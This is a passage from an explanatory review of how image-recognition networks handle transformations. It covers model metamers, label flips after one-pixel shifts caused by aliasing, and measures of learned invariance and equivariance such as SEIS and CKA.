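They also measured the error in matching the activations, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of different photographs. The error was between 8.5% and 26% at the settings they chose, and it was lowest at the last stage. The error compares activations, not pictures, so this doesn't mean that the last stage keeps the most information. That stage has only 1,000 numbers, and many different pictures can match them.

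The input has 154,587 pixel values and the next-to-last layer has 4,096 units, so at any picture, at least 150,491 independent directions of change leave all 4,096 activations the same, to first order. As with Berkes and Wiskott's single units, such directions exist regardless of what the network has learned.

Which of these pictures the search finds depends on the penalties. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a smoothness penalty a hundred times larger for the last stages than for the first, because this made the pictures easier to interpret. With a much smaller penalty, the activations still matched very well, but the pictures barely resembled anything natural. The bird parts must come from the network and not from the smoothing, as with the beetles in Yosinski and colleagues' pictures. But the published reconstructions show only the smoother pictures of those that the network treats as nearly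 the same.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's features. It recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities alone. The classifier's output therefore carries some information about a picture's colour and layout. However, the second network may supply some of the colours itself, like the generator that Nguyen and colleagues used later.

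### Pictures that only the network can recognise

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they contain different wavelengths but look the same colour to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

Their search also started from noise and matched the activations of a photograph at one stage of a network, but in the main experiments it did so without a penalty to make the picture look natural. Each stage gets its input only from earlier ones, so a match at one stage carries through to the final label. They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better, by three measures, than those of random pairs of photographs match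 each other.

People saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. They recognised metamers from the early stages of ten image classifiers, five of them trained on larger datasets, but their accuracy was near chance for metamers from the latest stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. People's errors on them had no reliable pattern, which suggests that the pictures did not consistently resemble a wrong category either. Feather and colleagues got the same result with two networks that recognise spoken words and with four image networks trained without labels.

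So these networks have invariances that people lack. The experiment doesn't show that they lack invariances people have, because a network could recognise a dog from every angle and also classify certain kinds of noise as a dog. Feather and colleagues also tested networks of the same design that had been trained to resist adversarial examples, and found that their metamers were much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. So the strange metamers can't be wholly explained by a layer having far fewer units than the picture has pixels. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also made the metamers easier to recognise, but not by as much.

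The late-layer metamers of one network were often unrecognisable to other networks as well, and how well other networks recognised them was a good predictor of how well people would. This suggests that much of the odd behaviour is specific to each network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Its search switches between several networks every few steps, so one picture has to satisfy them all. Late-layer metamers for single networks were again unrecognisable, but those for groups of convolutional networks could look natural.

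### One-pixel shifts

Metamers reveal invariances that a network should not have, but classifiers also lack some invariances that their designers assumed. For example, convolution and pooling should make a classifier's output almost insensitive to small shifts of the image. Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* by shifting images by a single pixel.

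They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, six trained networks and four kinds of change:

- cutting a square out of the photograph, then moving the square by one pixel
- shrinking the photograph to about 100 pixels, placing it on a black background, then moving it by one pixel
- the same, with the background filled in to blend with the photograph
- keeping the small photograph in place but enlarging it by one pixel

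People can't see the difference between the two pictures in any of these pairs. For two published versions of ResNet50, the top label changed 6% and 14% of the time with the first method, and 20% and 29% with the black background. Azulay and Weiss did not search for the most harmful shift, unlike someone making an adversarial example.

If two categories are almost tied, the top label can flip even when the network's output hardly changes. They therefore also measured the change in the probability of the original top label. On the black background, ResNet50's probability changed by about 9 percentage points on average, too much for near-ties to explain all the flips.

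### Why convolution and pooling are not enough

The reasoning behind convolution is correct if a detector runs at every position. When the picture moves by one pixel, the detector's response map moves by one pixel too, and its sum stays the same. But most networks keep only every second or fourth position in several of their layers. Suppose a detector fires only when an eye is exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps only even positions, the sum is 1 when the eye is on an even pixel and 0 when it is on an odd one.

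The steps multiply from layer to layer, reaching 60 pixels in InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested. The design therefore guarantees exact invariance only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or 1 in 3,600 shifts.

Skipping positions does no harm if the skipped responses can be worked out from the remaining ones. Let r(x) be the response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the layer keeps. Azulay and Weiss call the detector "shiftable" if

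r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

for some fixed interpolation function B. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is the sum of B over all positions. A shift of the picture leaves the left side unchanged, so it also leaves the sum over the kept positions unchanged. According to the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable only if the layer samples it at least twice as often as its finest wave repeats. Sharp detectors, which respond at one position and not at the next, break this rule.

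The usual remedy is to blur a map before skipping positions. This works in a linear system, but a rectifier can undo it. Here a detector responds at one of two neighbouring positions, and the blur uses weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1:

| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
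| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| After subtracting 5 and rectifying | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

(Azulay and Weiss print 6 instead of the final 1, apparently because they leave values above 5 unchanged.) The sums are equal before the rectifier, which sets everything to zero in one case but not in the other.

In experiments with real networks, a one-pixel shift on a black background still changed the label about 15% of the time after blurring was added. Azulay and Weiss then trained a small network that skips no positions. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary version, at roughly 80% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Such a network would take too much computation for large photographs.

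Blurring seems to remove some of the invariances that people don't share. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial examples equally well. People recognised metamers much more often when they came from the version that blurred its feature maps before downsampling them.

Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Zeiler and Fergus had found the top layer more stable, but they plotted how far the activations moved under shifts of many sizes, whereas Azulay and Weiss counted changed labels after a one-pixel shift. A classifier trained only on early layers must also rely on simple clues such as colour, which could by itself make its labels stable.

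### What shifted training pictures teach

Training could in principle make up for the design, because these networks learned from randomly placed crops and so were as likely to see a photograph as a copy of it shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that such training teaches invariance only for pictures like those in the training set, and photographers compose their pictures in predictable ways. In nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, the dog's face is in close-up at the centre.

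To test the argument, they measured how typical each test photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, using activations near the top of ResNet50. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. The network's confidence also predicted how stable a label was, but less well than similarity to the training photographs did.

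This also explains why the labels changed so often for small pictures on a black background. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged the pictures to nearly the networks' input size, the rate of changed labels dropped from about 30% to about 10% in the newer networks.

### Shifts in large pretrained models

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether more varied training data might fix the problem, using networks trained on far larger collections, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop sideways within a 256-pixel photograph, which removes one column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the other.

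They checked whether the label stayed the same and whether the network's feature vector kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 photographs of the same category. They ran each check with a random shift and with the worst shift available. AFC is a convolutional network redesigned to avoid aliasing.

| Unchanged after a one-pixel shift (%) | Label, random | Label, worst | Neighbour, random | Neighbour, worst |
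|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |

Large training sets did not reliably improve stability. OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than ResNet50's, and DINOv2 did no better than ConvNeXt-L. The neighbour test probably exaggerates the problem, because two photographs of the same category can be almost equally close to the image being tested, and a tiny change can then swap their order. Changes in the labels better indicate how much an ordinary user would notice.

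AFC's design guarantees the same output when a picture is shifted with wrap-around, so that pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. Its nearest neighbour still changed for 10% of photographs under the worst realistic shift, because realistic shifts bring new pixels into view. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer with a similar design, which gave consistent answers about 99% of the time under wrap-around shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel. It was less stable under realistic shifts, though still more stable than comparable transformers, and it needed extra computation.

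Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that does not change the network. A fixed rule scores every slightly smaller crop of the picture, and only the highest-scoring crop is given to the network. A shifted picture contains almost all the same crops, so the rule usually selects the same one and the network receives identical input. With this rule, DINOv2 kept the same neighbour for 94.7% of photographs under the worst shift, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The whole system became more invariant although no unit in the network had changed, so stable outputs are weak evidence that the units are invariant.

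*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that shifts of a few pixels, small rotations and added padding still cause substantial instability in models that answer questions about images. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), transformers trained on finite data learn only approximate invariance, and the errors for single transformations can compound when several occur together.

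### Equivariance

Suppose that a layer has one unit for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, the first unit falls silent and the second starts to fire. Both fail a test of invariance, but the layer has lost nothing, because anyone who knows the old activations can work out the new ones. The layer is equivariant. In the definition that Quiroga and colleagues use, a function f is equivariant to a change t if there is a matching change t′ of its output such that

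f(t(x)) = t′(f(x))

for every picture x. Invariance is the special case in which t′ leaves the output alone.

A low invariance score can mean that a layer has rearranged its information in an orderly way or that it has lost information about the object. A high score is ambiguous too, because a layer with a constant output is also invariant. Some tasks need both invariance and information about the transformation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), for example, describes a test in which a model has to recognise that two pictures show the same thing and identify whether one is a rotated or resized copy.

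Zeiler and Fergus had already run a similar small test. They covered the left eye in photographs of five dogs and noted which activations rose and which fell. If a layer represents eyes consistently, the same activations should change in the same direction for every dog. In layer 5, the disagreement between dogs was 0.069 for the left eye and 0.107 for randomly chosen parts of the picture. In layer 7 the figures were closer, at 0.068 and 0.073, perhaps because that layer does more to distinguish breeds.

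*What DINO saw (2026)* describes a more recent test of DINOv2, in which a simple classifier learned to label the parts of a photograph from the model's features for each patch. Each picture was changed before its features were computed, and the change was then reversed on the features before the classifier saw them. The average overlap between predicted and true areas was 0.762 for unchanged pictures, 0.760 for pictures rolled sideways with wrap-around, 0.476 for upside-down pictures, and 0.456 for pictures given a quarter turn.

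So DINOv2's features shift with the picture when it is rolled, but they do not simply rotate with it when it is rotated. The roll result doesn't conflict with the one-pixel results, because a roll can be reversed exactly on a grid of patches only when it shifts the picture by whole patches. The low scores for rotated pictures are harder to interpret, because the features could contain all the same information in an arrangement the classifier never learned to use.

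### Measuring every unit in a network

The 2009 score needs a firing threshold for each unit. Quiroga and colleagues proposed a measure that does without one. They run n pictures through the network, each in m transformed versions, and write a unit's activations in a table with one row per picture and one column per transformation. The measure is

average variance within rows / average variance within columns

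The numerator measures how much the activation varies across transformations of the same picture, and the denominator measures how much it varies between pictures. Suppose a unit outputs 4 and 6 for the upright and rotated versions of one picture, and 9 and 11 for those of another. The variance is 2 between the versions of each picture and 12.5 between the two pictures in each orientation, so the measure is 0.16. Rotation changes this unit's output much less than a change of picture does. A value of 0 means complete invariance, and a value above 1 means that the output varies more across transformations than between pictures.

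Dividing by the variation between pictures solves the problem of scale in Zeiler and Fergus's plots. It also keeps a unit with a constant output from counting as invariant. Both variances are zero for such a unit, and Quiroga and colleagues set the ratio to 1 in that case.

They found that a network's pattern of invariance depended on the dataset and the transformation, but hardly on the network's random starting weights. A measurement made on handwritten digits may therefore not carry over to photographs. The measure also treats each unit separately, so it can't show whether a layer has lost information or passed it from one unit to another.

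### Separate scores for equivariance and invariance

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores each layer for equivariance and invariance. It finds a weighted sum of positions in the maps for the original picture and another in the maps for the transformed picture, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The equivariance score is the average correlation over these pairs. The invariance score is the same average, except that each correlation counts only as far as the two sets of weights agree. If the activations simply move one column to the right, the correlations stay high but the weights differ, so the layer scores well for equivariance and badly for invariance.

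Researchers applied small random rotations, shifts and changes of size to photographs and compared several classifiers trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end, where invariance reached 0.14. EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, ended with an invariance of 0.28. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, equivariance started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle layers and ended at 0.47, while invariance stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06.

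Lin and colleagues left out the class token, an extra list of numbers that combines information from all the patches and from which ViT-B/16 makes its prediction. Their results therefore don't show that the transformer's answers are unstable, since the patch representations could depend on position even if the class token does not.

Training with transformed pictures raised both scores. In the deepest layers of a ResNet-18, equivariance rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41, so a layer can gain one property without losing the other. In an ordinary training run, both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Zeiler and Fergus had found that the detectors in upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop. A layer may therefore reach its final level of invariance well before its detectors take their final form, although the two experiments used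 different networks and data.

### A measure that ranked an untrained network first

The SEIS scores track information that moves between positions but not between units. In the made-up layer with horizontal and vertical edge detectors, a quarter turn moves activity between units, as happens in "steerable" networks built to be exactly equivariant to rotation. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters found in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) that SEIS counts such an exchange as a loss of information.

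An earlier measure, the local equivariance error, fails more badly. It is the change in the features under a small rotation divided by the size of the features, and it relies on an assumption about how the features should change. Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to four networks that take sets of points as input and compared it with a measure based on centred kernel alignment (CKA). Lower values mean more equivariance in both columns.

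| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The untrained network ranked first because its features were nearly constant, so rotating the points hardly changed them. The network designed to be equivariant ranked last because its features rotate in a way the measure does not account for.

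CKA avoids both problems by comparing similarities between pictures. For a set of pictures, let K be the table of similarities between their activations, after subtracting the average, and K′ the same table for the transformed pictures. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

If the transformation only rotates or reflects all the activations together, every similarity stays the same and CKA is 1. CKA can be computed without knowing which rotation or reflection it was. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a value of 1 does not prove it.

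Schlesinger and colleagues then measured ordinary networks on six tasks, including image recognition and predicting fluid flow, with ten random starts for each. Training with rotated copies raised CKA in the last layer on most tasks. Colouring black-and-white photographs was an exception, possibly because it depends more on texture than on position.

CKA can match features across an unspecified rotation, but it misses the aliasing that Azulay and Weiss blamed for errors after one-pixel shifts. When Schlesinger and colleagues subsampled a feature map, a direct measure of equivariance error rose by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA did not detect the change. Blurring the map before subsampling reduced the error to 0.153.
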